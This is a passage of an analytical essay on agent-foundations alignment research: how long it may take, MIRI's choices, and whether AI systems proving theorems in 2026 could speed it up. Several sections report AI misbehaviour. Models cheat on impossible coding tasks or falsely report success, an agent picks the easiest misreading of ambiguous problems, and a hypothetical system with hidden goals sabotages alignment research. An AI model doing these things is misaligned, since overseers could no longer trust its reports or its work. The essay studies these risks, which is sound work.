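These cases support the people who gave the warnings more than they support the mathematics. Someone who had never heard of AIXI could have predicted that AI systems would exploit flaws in their scoring, because the evolved oscillator had already done so in 2002. The 2019 warning came mostly from informal reasoning about machine learning. An observation supports a theory of ideal agents in particular only if people without the theory would not have expected it. The result on universal prediction comes closer to this standard, but it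 concerns prediction, not goals.

Other forecasts have done badly. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a small project could build a system that improved itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. So far, capabilities have come from enormous investments by several competing companies, and each new model has usually been only months ahead of its rivals. The theoretical agenda of 2014 also gave little hint that the first broadly capable systems would learn mainly by predicting human text. Christiano, by contrast, wrote in November 2016 that people might build "prosaic" AGI, meaning human-level AI that requires no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and that researchers should work out how to align it. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, says this has become more or less the standard way of thinking in AI safety. Christiano had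 only called prosaic AGI conceivable, a claim that could hardly have turned out false, but his advice about what to study was good.

The most important predictions are still too vague to check. The coherence arguments imply that a sufficiently advanced system will look like an expected-utility maximiser, but nobody has said how advanced it must be. The claim that sufficiently capable systems will seek power or resist correction has the same problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (evhub, 2025), who works at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. These views can both be right, but a pessimist can explain any well-behaved model by saying that it isn't capable enough yet. Good behaviour will therefore count against the theory only if theorists say in advance how capable a system must be before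 they expect problems.

Funders have had to judge the research without a clear record of this kind. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety, asked its technical advisers and outside academics to review MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might support. It compared the work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it valued the institute's role in drawing attention to AI risk.

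A year later the foundation awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. One reason was a very positive review of "Logical Induction" by a leading machine learning researcher. That paper came out only in September 2016, so the earlier verdict may have been too harsh about the quality of the research. The foundation's change of mind is much weaker evidence against the criticism about relevance to risk, because logical induction is still far too slow to run and has not yet produced a prediction about any trained network.

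## Why researchers expect the work to take a long time

Some theorists expect the research to take decades however much money it gets. They argue that much of it is serial, meaning that each step depends on the last, so it takes a certain amount of time no matter how many people join. For example, researchers can't prove theorems about a concept until someone has defined it. Testing a language model on a thousand tasks is parallel work, because people can split up the tasks and do them at the same time. Open Philanthropy may therefore have judged MIRI's agenda too soon when it gave its first verdict within about two years of the agenda's release.

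### The 1,000-person-year model

In 2022 Nate Soares, co-author of MIRI's 2014 agenda, illustrated the problem with a deliberately simple model. Suppose aligning a human-level AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that each take one person five years and can all be worked on at once. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each and can't be sped up.

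| Researchers | Years until all the work is finished |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 25 |

In Soares's example, doubling the number of people working on alignment halves the time it takes, but only up to 40 people. Adding more people doesn't shorten the work below 25 years. If advanced AI is 26 years away, 40 people finish a year before it arrives. If someone brings it forward by two years, the effort fails even with 10,000 people. It would still fail if that person also completed all 900 years of the work that can be done in parallel. Soares was answering AI researchers who say that their work makes AI more capable but helps alignment even more. He thinks they mostly help with the parallel work and use up time needed for the work that must be done in sequence.

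Two years are decisive here only because the model fixes the date at which advanced AI arrives. If AI were instead equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 45 years from now, the serial work would have a 50% chance of being ready in time, and bringing AI forward by two years would lower this to 45%. That is a serious loss, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

Yudkowsky (2013) had made a similar argument about the whole economy in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* ("FAI" means friendly AI, which most people now call aligned AI). According to *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, he reasoned that safety research probably relies more than other AI research on insights that build on one another, so faster growth would speed up AI more than safety.

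This argument is about relative speed, so it also requires that building advanced AI doesn't involve long stretches of serial work. A reader of Soares's post pointed out that if it does, speeding up only the parallel parts may hardly make advanced AI arrive sooner.

### Waiting for the right concepts

Soares considered the figure of 25 years optimistic, and he didn't derive it from data. He thinks aligning AI may require new concepts on the scale of Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, and he doubts anyone could have produced those without years of concentrated thought. He also thinks fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, until a new generation learns enough from them to see their flaws and is young enough to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however large the field becomes.

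His examples support a shorter wait than 25 years. Einstein took eight years to get from the central idea of general relativity in 1907 to the final equations in 1915. Grothendieck worked through his programme with many collaborators in a seminar during the 1960s.

Quantum physics fits the generational story better. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, but physicists had no general theory until 1925, and several of its creators were in their early twenties. They and their colleagues then worked out most of the basic theory in about two years. This suggests that a field can wait a long time for the right concepts, after which many people can contribute at once.

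Soares expects alignment research to divide in a similar way. Many people can observe the behaviour of current AI systems in parallel, and with good enough tools, many might also study how one system thinks. Finding the right theoretical framework depends much more on steps that must be done in order. More talent and money may well flow into alignment once dangerous systems are close, but they would not provide more time, and Soares expects a handful of years at best after the first crude human-level systems.

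### Do researchers add up?

Soares also doubts that alignment researchers "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. He finds that each new person capable of leading research starts in a new direction. Yudkowsky, Christiano, Wentworth and Kosoy, for example, don't do much to speed up one another's programmes. Good assistants and support might double one leader's pace, but Soares tried several ways of getting leaders to work in the same direction, and they all failed.

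If every programme took 30 years to succeed, starting a hundred new ones would not bring the solution forward, because the oldest would still finish first. But Soares agrees that programmes differ in length, so running more of them can shorten the wait considerably. If each takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely, a single programme takes 30 years on average, while the quickest of nine started together takes 14 on average. This assumes that all nine would eventually work and that people would recognise the first success.

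Researchers may also fail to stack because the field is small. A reader who had worked in academia guessed that two competent researchers on a new problem have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of thinking alike and getting on well enough to make each other more productive. At 1 in 500, a field of ten people, with 45 possible pairs, has about a 9% chance of containing a good match. A field of 100 people has 4,950 pairs and would contain about ten good matches.

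Soares's claim is too strong as a description of the theoretical work. Yudkowsky and Christiano both helped write the 2014 paper on programs that cooperate by finding proofs. Christiano also helped invent reflective oracles, which Leike, Wyeth, Meulemans and their colleagues later built on. Aryal and colleagues built working agents from Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism. But in most of these cases, the later researchers started with a precise definition that someone else had found. Soares's claim is more plausible for the earlier stage, when people don't yet agree on what they are trying to define.

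### No agreed problems and little feedback

Researchers cannot easily divide up a problem that nobody has stated. In the interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano said that alignment researchers disagreed more than people in established fields and lacked a mature method that everyone expected to make progress. He did see some convergence, since groups at OpenAI that had started from different proposals were running increasingly similar experiments, and he felt closer to DeepMind's safety researchers than before.

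That convergence involved people who could run experiments. Theorists get much less feedback of this kind, so their mistakes can last longer. Omohundro made an early version of the coherence argument in 2007, and in 2023 Thornley published his objection that no theorem supports it. Experiments on language models now offer some feedback, especially about what training does, but they can't easily show whether a definition of agency will hold for a much more capable system.

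Theorists may also have to wait for results from other fields. Ord, whose essay on timing comes up below, compares this to building a skyscraper, where each storey must be in place before work on the next can start. If three problems take eight years each, people can solve them all in eight years when the problems are independent, but need 24 when each requires the answer to the one before.

Agent foundations has at least one chain of problems in which progress on one seems to depend on another. Soares and Fallenstein thought that a theory of embedded agents would need a theory of logical uncertainty. Logical induction provided much of that theory in 2016, but nine years later Demski and colleagues were still trying to combine it with updateless decision theory. However, Richens and colleagues didn't need an agreed definition of agency to prove that capable agents must have world models,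 and Thornley didn't need a settled decision theory to develop his shutdown proposal. The chain is therefore a good reason to expect a complete theory of embedded agents to take a long time, but not to expect the same of every useful result.

### From question to answer

The time earlier questions took to answer can make the wait look very long. The logician Haim Gaifman studied probabilities for logical sentences in 1964, the same year Solomonoff published universal induction. The table compares how long these and some other questions went without a formal answer.

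| Question | Asked | Formal answer | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a mechanical procedure decide whether any given statement follows from a set of axioms? | 1928 | 1936 (no) | 8 |
| How should a reasoner assign probabilities to logical sentences? | 1964 | 2016 (logical induction) | 52 |
| How can universal induction cover an agent inside its own world? | 1964 | 2025 (embedded universal agents) | 61 |
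| Can players who learn about each other have beliefs with a grain of truth? | 1993 | 2025 (a full proof for known repeated games) | 32 |
| How can a reasoner trust its later self, despite Löb's theorem? | 2013 | 2016 (the self-trust theorem, for beliefs only) | 3 |

These intervals measure how much time passed, not how much work people did. For most of the 52 years before logical induction, very few people were trying to work out how a reasoner with limited computing time could assign sensible probabilities. The interval could be that long because the work took 52 years of steps that had to be done in order, or because people neglected the problem for 49 years and then worked on it for three.

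The starting dates are also debatable. Solomonoff's 1964 work was about prediction, and Hutter added an agent only decades later. Researchers invented reflective oracles in 2015, and Meulemans and colleagues used them for embedded universal agents in 2025. Counting from 2015 instead of 1964 shortens the interval from 61 years to 10.

The question from 1928 received far more attention because David Hilbert, one of the most famous mathematicians alive, had posed it. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently answered it in 1936. This suggests that a well-stated problem can be solved fairly quickly when several strong researchers work on it, although this is only one case. The table also leaves out questions that still have no agreed answer, such as what to do in Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969.

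The research group AI Impacts collected a larger sample in 2014, from conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, and updated it in 2020. Its *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, so half are still open a century after someone proposes them. At that rate, about 16% are resolved within 25 years.

AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the figure. One likely bias is that a conjecture proved after two years has little time to become famous. The figure also predates 2026, when OpenAI's Astra model solved three problems posed by Paul Erdős and made seven other mathematical advances (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

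The times to proof closely fit an exponential curve, and this fit is more informative than the half-life. It means that an old unsolved conjecture is about as likely to be solved next year as a new one. If proofs required long chains of steps, hardly any conjectures would be solved early on. For example, if each conjecture needed four breakthroughs in a row, each with the same constant chance of coming in any given year, and the half-life were 100 years, only about 1.4% would be solved in the first 25 years, compared with 16% on the exponential curve. The exponential fit is weak evidence against long chains being typical, since a mixture of easy and hard conjectures could hide their effect on the curve.

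In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, Christiano instead considers algorithmic problems generated at random. Many would be impossible to solve. Of the rest, many would take a year of effort, and many of those left would take 10 or 100 years. He thinks clean problems that are possible but extremely hard are rare, so alignment has a reasonable chance of being fairly easy. He adds that many technical problems seem intractable until people solve them after ten years of work.

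Christiano's sample is less biased towards famous, difficult problems than a list from Wikipedia. But it contains only problems that someone has already stated clearly, while much of agent foundations is an attempt to find the right statement. Christiano expects messier problems to take more effort. His estimate is a good reason not to assume that a precise shutdown problem will take 25 years, but it provides little information about how long people will need to work out what an agent is.

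### Would faster progress matter?

Christiano also disagrees with Soares about how harmful it would be to speed up AI. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin asked about making all AI research, including safety research, 20% faster. Christiano thought this would matter little for alignment, because it would mostly make everything happen sooner. He thought the remaining effects were small and could be good or bad.

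His answer depends on the difference between serial and parallel research, though he didn't mention it. In Soares's model, a 20% speed-up means advanced AI arrives in about 21.7 years instead of 26. If the serial research also becomes 20% faster, it takes about 20.8 years instead of 25 and is still ready in time. If it still takes 25 years, it finishes more than three years late. Better tools could speed up one person's thinking, but hiring more people would not.

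Elsewhere in the interview, Christiano says it would be good to have twice as many AI researchers if half of them cared about the long-term future, even though this would leave less time to work on alignment. He thinks a field like that would handle problems better as they came up. Soares would probably refuse that trade. Christiano also suggests that faster progress now could make later progress steadier, if AI developers were already using most of the available computing power. That might leave more time in the period when researchers have powerful systems to study.

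The two views are easier to reconcile if they apply to different kinds of research. Christiano wanted more people to work on theory, human reasoning and machine learning experiments, but he found it hard to see how to spend money on theory. Soares likewise thinks extra people help most with experiments. They disagree mainly about how much of alignment depends on deep theory, and neither has a measurement that could settle the question.

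### What to do early

Even if some research has to start early, other research may be better done later. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, considers when to do different kinds of work on risks that could permanently ruin humanity's future. People see distant threats poorly, so early research may address the wrong risk or the wrong part of it. Someone else might also do the work later, with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

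Other work is more valuable early. Changing a field's direction saves more effort the sooner it happens, and people have longer to use skills they learn early in their careers. Early recruiting can help even more. Ord thought one early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. He therefore recommended concentrating on direction, skills and growth for the following decade, then doing more research on specific risks in the decades after that.

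Ord included serial research among the reasons to start early, citing Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, which explains why adding programmers to a late project tends to delay it further. But he was less sure of this reason than of any other, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most, far short of Soares's 25 years. He also allowed for some early research to find out whether a risk was real, to attract academics, or to keep a movement from becoming too abstract.

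By that reasoning, the early papers in agent foundations may have been worth writing mainly because they drew people into the field and showed which problems were precise enough to study. Ord's advice also depended on when he gave it. He relied on surveys in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave it the same chance by 2050. The decade he set aside for building the field ended in 2024, so his schedule now favours more direct research.

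In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan a portfolio of work that allows for this uncertainty. Long research programmes can have a place in such a portfolio even if advanced AI will probably arrive before they finish. If there is a 20% chance that advanced AI takes more than 25 years to arrive, a 25-year programme has at most a 20% chance of being ready in time. That may justify some funding if the result would be valuable and few other people are working on it, but it is a poor reason to give the programme most of the money.

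### MIRI closes its team

By 2024 AI had advanced so quickly that Soares and Yudkowsky, the MIRI leaders who had set up its Agent Foundations team, no longer had much hope that such work would produce significant results in time. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast put human-level AI nine years away. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers.

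MIRI's leadership considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it operate as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided that a complete separation made most sense. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024), Abram Demski says more bluntly that MIRI eliminated the team. He had lost much of his research time in the first half of the year to the decision process, and then to applying for grants and jobs.

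The decision was part of a larger change of strategy. Harlan Stewart, who joined MIRI to work on communications, explained that the institute had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. MIRI therefore made public communication and policy its priorities. As a first step, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI projects.

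A reader objected that a halt is useful only if people do something with the extra time, so MIRI should keep supporting research that the future would need. A MIRI staff member replied that the institute still funded some alignment research and was glad that agent foundations existed, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in this approach to support it themselves. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should first use the time to find ways to make humans more intelligent, then leave alignment to those smarter humans. MIRI's research manager, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the new priorities and thought the institute could contribute more through research, including technical work to support regulation.

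In Soares's model, if human-level AI is nine years away and the longest piece of serial research takes 25, governments have to delay AI by at least 16 years. If the longest piece takes eight years, as general relativity did, the research doesn't require a delay. Nobody has shown which figure is closer, so governments can't use the model to decide how long a halt should last. The model does imply that if the research takes 25 years, someone has to continue it during the halt, because each year without that work would lengthen the delay by a year.

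## Whether AI systems can supply the theory in time

Soares's model includes 25 years of serial research, which he assumed people would do. More people wouldn't shorten that research, but faster thinking would. In 2026, AI systems finished some mathematics in days that would probably have taken people years. If they could do the same for a theory of agents, researchers might not need to start decades in advance.

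### Eleven days, 88 hours and several months

In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude produced the first computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had accepted a proof since the 1990s, but nobody had written all of it in Lean, a language for mathematical arguments that a computer can check step by step. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform Claude used, the work took 11 days, and the proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* compares the 11 days with a five-year, £1 million grant for people to do the same task, a period about 166 times as long. But Claude had a head start. Anthropic says that the opening of the proof follows the human project's plan and that 106 files come from earlier work. The code is also not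 yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics.

Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had taken 88 hours that month to prove finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations ("Why would you ruin your career?"). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours don't include some of the time it took to find the method.

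On 20 November, after months of work with Claude, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) retells Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and no paper explains it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the code the day after its release, and that computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects people to need years to distil the proof's ideas.

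Mathematicians had long agreed on how to state all three problems. The certifiers worked so quickly partly because Mathlib already contained a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers have not agreed on a formal version of "this agent accepts correction", and finding one is a large part of the work in agent foundations.

### A week for Hironaka's theorem

The AI safety startup Resolution has come closer to the theory that alignment researchers need. It had agents write a Lean proof of the resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. In singular learning theory, researchers use this theorem to simplify the loss near its lowest points so that they can calculate the learning coefficient.

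Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how the company did it. A researcher first worked with agents on a high-level plan that a person could follow and a 112-page plan that broke the argument into small steps and kept close to the published literature. An orchestrating agent then assigned the work to other agents, which did mathematics on paper, wrote Lean or checked that the project was on track. The job took about a week, used an estimated $135,000 of computing and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean.

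Resolution has since used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory, and it hopes this work will help it shape how models learn. This is good evidence that AI can speed up theory relevant to safety. A startup can now take on a task that would once have taken experts so long that few would have tried it. But the agents did not shorten the earlier work, in which Hironaka proved the theorem and Watanabe saw why it matters for learning.

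### Correct answers to the wrong problem

AI systems have done worse on problems with ambiguous wording. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested a Google DeepMind agent called Aletheia on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians set aside 12 as ambiguous and graded the other 200.

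| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, 50 missed what Erdős had meant. When a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer, even if an expert would have seen at once that the reading was wrong. Nine of the 13 problems it answered as intended already had solutions in the literature.

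An AI system asked for an agent that provably never resists shutdown could also give the easy answer of an agent that does nothing. Soares and colleagues ruled this out by requiring the agent to pursue its normal goal until someone presses the shutdown button. Such requirements are obvious once written down, but an AI system can exploit any omission.

Feng and colleagues ran the test in December 2025 with a weaker model than the one they had a month later, so the share of flawed answers is surely out of date. Newer evidence about definitions comes from *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), in which Ilin and Nugent had Claude Code formalise a graduate-level theorem of Alexander Grothendieck's from a textbook proof. They wrote the statement themselves, using only definitions already in Mathlib, so that the agent couldn't make the theorem trivial by redefining its terms. The agent completed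 the proof in nine active days. It wrote 62 definitions along the way, and an expert reviewer found only one of them properly done. For example, it defined one object only for the case it needed, when a library would need the general version. The agent then spent about two weeks responding to the review and made every specific change to a theorem that the reviewer had asked for, but its definitions didn't noticeably improve.

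This evidence comes from one project, whose only reviewer was also an author, and a definition that is awkward to reuse can still be correct. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a more serious error. An agent copying a long definition of some rules of proof left out the last condition. Such conditions stop someone from assuming that one number is even and concluding that every number is. Later, an agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that used the definition, and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. The study also found that agents which inherit a false statement tend to work around it instead of fixing it.

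The weakness has persisted through several new models. In October, *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026) tested whether an agent could state later theorems using definitions written by five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers checked 20 apparent failures by hand and traced all 20 to real defects or poor choices in the definitions. In November, *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) found that agents fill in gaps that human mathematicians have deliberately left for later.

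These studies concern definitions of things mathematicians already understand, whereas in agent foundations the concept itself may be missing. In a March 2026 LessWrong thread, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one researcher said a colleague tried to hand work to language models about once a day. The models were useful for finding known results and writing code, and occasionally completed a proof by combining known facts, but were "almost always useless" for anything novel. Someone later asked whether the newer models Fable and Sol had changed this. The researcher was still testing them, and said they were better at what earlier models already did fairly well. The person who asked had noticed no significant difference, but had done hardly any testing.

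These are the impressions of a few people, and the autumn's proofs make it harder to believe that AI systems can't have new ideas. Agent foundations researchers lack a quick way to tell whether a new idea is the right one. A wrong definition of agency may seem fine for years, whereas Lean gives an error message when a proof fails.

### How many years would be left

Suppose 10 of Soares's 25 serial years are for proving theorems and 15 are for finding the right concepts. If AI makes the proofs 100 times faster, they take about five weeks, and the whole programme still takes 15.1 years. Making the proofs a million times faster would save only those five weeks. The general formula is

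years left = C/c + P/p

where C is the years of conceptual work, P is the years of proof work, and c and p are how many times faster AI makes each. The table assumes that p is 100.

| Speed-up of conceptual work | 10 of the 25 years are proofs | 20 of the 25 years are proofs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 5.2 |
| 2 times | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| 5 times | 3.1 | 1.2 |

Even a modest speed-up of conceptual work would therefore matter more than any further improvement at proofs, though nobody has measured how much of the work is conceptual and how much is proof.

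The split is also less clean than the formula implies, because people often discover that a definition is wrong by proving things about it. Soares and colleagues worked out what an agent compensated for shutdown would do with its successors, and so discovered that compensation fails. RESI, a new institute for the foundations of safe superintelligence whose founders include cryptographers, says that in cryptography "definitions and constructions develop together", and that an impossibility result may show that a problem needs restating. If a third of the 15 conceptual years went on testing definitions in this way, fast proofs would save most of those five years too, leaving about 10.

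The best reason to expect AI to help with concepts before it can invent them is that it could make them faster to test. A theorist with a vague idea could write down 20 versions of it in a morning and have the consequences of each by the evening. The theorist would still have to think of the idea and recognise which consequences are absurd.

### Too many copies of one researcher

AI companies could also run a very large number of agents on the conceptual work at once. Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard models of AI progress overestimate how much this would help, because in those models enough researchers can make progress at any speed. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they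 would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

Trammell thinks the number of researchers who can usefully work at once is always limited, and that the limit depends on the tools for dividing up work and combining the results. If those tools improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, progress accelerates as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly, progress accelerates less, and if they improve slowly enough, it speeds up once but doesn't keep accelerating.

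Claude's work on Fermat illustrates such a limit. Anthropic reports that in the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to the Columbia platform, which kept a graph of theorem statements that showed them what to try next. Resolution's 112-page plan served a similar purpose. Both tools require people or agents to know roughly what the intermediate steps are in advance. Nobody can draw such a graph for the problem of defining agency, so 10,000 agents probably wouldn't get much further on it than ten.

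Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Soares complained that among human researchers, each leader starts in a new direction. Copies of a model could have the opposite problem and all start in the same wrong direction. Trammell expects companies to eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

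The same limits apply to building more capable AI, where researchers have to wait for training runs to finish. Theorists don't have this delay, so the limits might help them catch up. But capability researchers have something close to a score for their results, which makes their work easier to divide among agents.

### Half-finished agendas as instructions

If AI systems will do much of the research, people could still start it for them. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that even a "hopelessly incomplete" research agenda is worth having because people can ask a capable AI system to continue it. Without one, they would have to rely more on the system's own judgement about what to study. He thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, which people working alone have little chance of making practical for decades.

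In a reply, Charbel-Raphaël accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but estimated that short timelines still cut the value of such research by about a factor of ten. It takes time away from safety work on current models or from policy. He also warned that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas, and suspected that theorists liked the argument because it justified what they were already doing.

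His factor of ten is a guess, but his point about other uses of the time is sound. Nesov shows that early theory has some value, but not that it beats the alternatives. Nesov's argument favours a particular kind of theory. A list of failed definitions, with the reasons they failed, would keep an AI system from repeating the failures, and clear tests for a good definition would make its answers easier to judge. A long proof built on today's definitions would be worth much less, since a machine could soon redo it in a week.

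Someone also has to assign the research agenda to the AI systems. Nikola Jurkovic thinks AI companies will pursue only directions that their leaders respect, so theorists should build credibility with those leaders. Wentworth answered that the leaders hardly matter as long as at least one company sells access to a model near the frontier, because researchers elsewhere can then use it for whatever they like. Others objected that companies may keep their best models, or most of their computing power, for internal use. The evidence so far favours Wentworth, since a startup paid for the work on Hironaka's theorem and the model that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem was roughly comparable to one that Anthropic sells. That could change quickly if companies stopped selling their best models.

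### Judging work that no program can check

Soares and Fallenstein thought it risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is. Aletheia's 50 answers to the wrong problems are a harmless example of this risk. People noticed those mistakes because they knew what Erdős had meant, but they may miss similar mistakes in a theory of corrigibility if they don't know what a good one would look like.

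Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, and his argument depends on how people can evaluate different kinds of research. They can judge some of it by whether a number goes up, and they can judge experiments and mathematics by well-tested methods. They can evaluate conceptual work, such as philosophy, only by thinking about it, and their record of reaching agreement that way is much weaker. Agent foundations involves both mathematical work, in its proofs, and conceptual work, in its definitions.

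Carlsmith's plan is to first automate the alignment research that is easy to check, then use it to improve how people evaluate the rest. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on whether a model trained on tasks people can check also does honest work on tasks they can't. The goal is an AI system that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building this should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which is a strong reply to anyone who thinks people must finish the whole theory themselves. But it doesn't show that people can build either, and Carlsmith lists many ways the plan could fail. A system with hidden goals might sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas, and alignment is a young field with few examples of good work to train on.

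*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that automating alignment research could go wrong even if the AI systems have no hidden goals. Training a system to win human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. The system may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't know to look for them. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the first sign of one could be the release of a dangerous system.

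Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people will combine many results into one judgement of safety. Suppose three arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But if all three rely on the same definition, and it has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that they all fail together is at least 5%, which is 50 times higher. Agents that share their training are likely to share assumptions like this.

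They don't think the problem is hopeless, and propose studying how well training on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that aren't checkable, which is close to what Carlsmith wants. Their objection seriously weakens a plan in which people hand the conceptual work to machines early and read the conclusions. It matters much less if people choose the definitions and machines prove the theorems, although the machines might then spend most of their time waiting for people. Each generation of systems would also help to judge the next, which raises the Löbian problem of trusting a smarter successor, except that the trust would rest on evidence instead of proofs.

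### Is the Riemann proof good news?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis set off an argument about whether this kind of plan can work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who said that people had named this result in advance more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that people can definitively test, including improving AI's ability to build AI.

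Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that powerful AI now looks closer but doesn't think catastrophe has become likelier. He thinks it is lucky for safety that AI became superhuman at research before it could act freely in the wider world. He also thinks Claude has proved trustworthy enough to work unsupervised for weeks, and argues that Alpöge wouldn't have noticed if Claude had falsely said that the problem was too hard. An AI system that can work through 175,000 Lean files might also be able to work through the billions of features inside a neural network, so the plan to automate safety research still has a chance.

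The proof is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than Snider suggests. Alpöge guided the work for months, and nobody had to trust Claude's answer, because Lean checked it. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those are older models, but a researcher who asks an AI system for a definition that doesn't exist is also giving it an impossible task, and has no program to catch a false answer.

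A commenter called Random Developer suspects that this would happen, because there may be no robust way to align a superintelligence. If there is none, an honest AI researcher would say so, people would tell it to try harder, and it would do its best. The proof is therefore excellent news if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. If alignment is far harder, the proof mainly shows that AI systems can now speed up AI research. Random Developer has only an intuition that it is far harder, and Snider has no measurement either.

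They agree on more than the titles of their posts suggest. Random Developer would also welcome an AI mathematician if alignment is solvable, especially if companies slowed down and put massive resources into the problem. But if the same systems that prove theorems in a week bring superintelligence to within five years, a programme with 15 years of conceptual work left will finish ten years too late.
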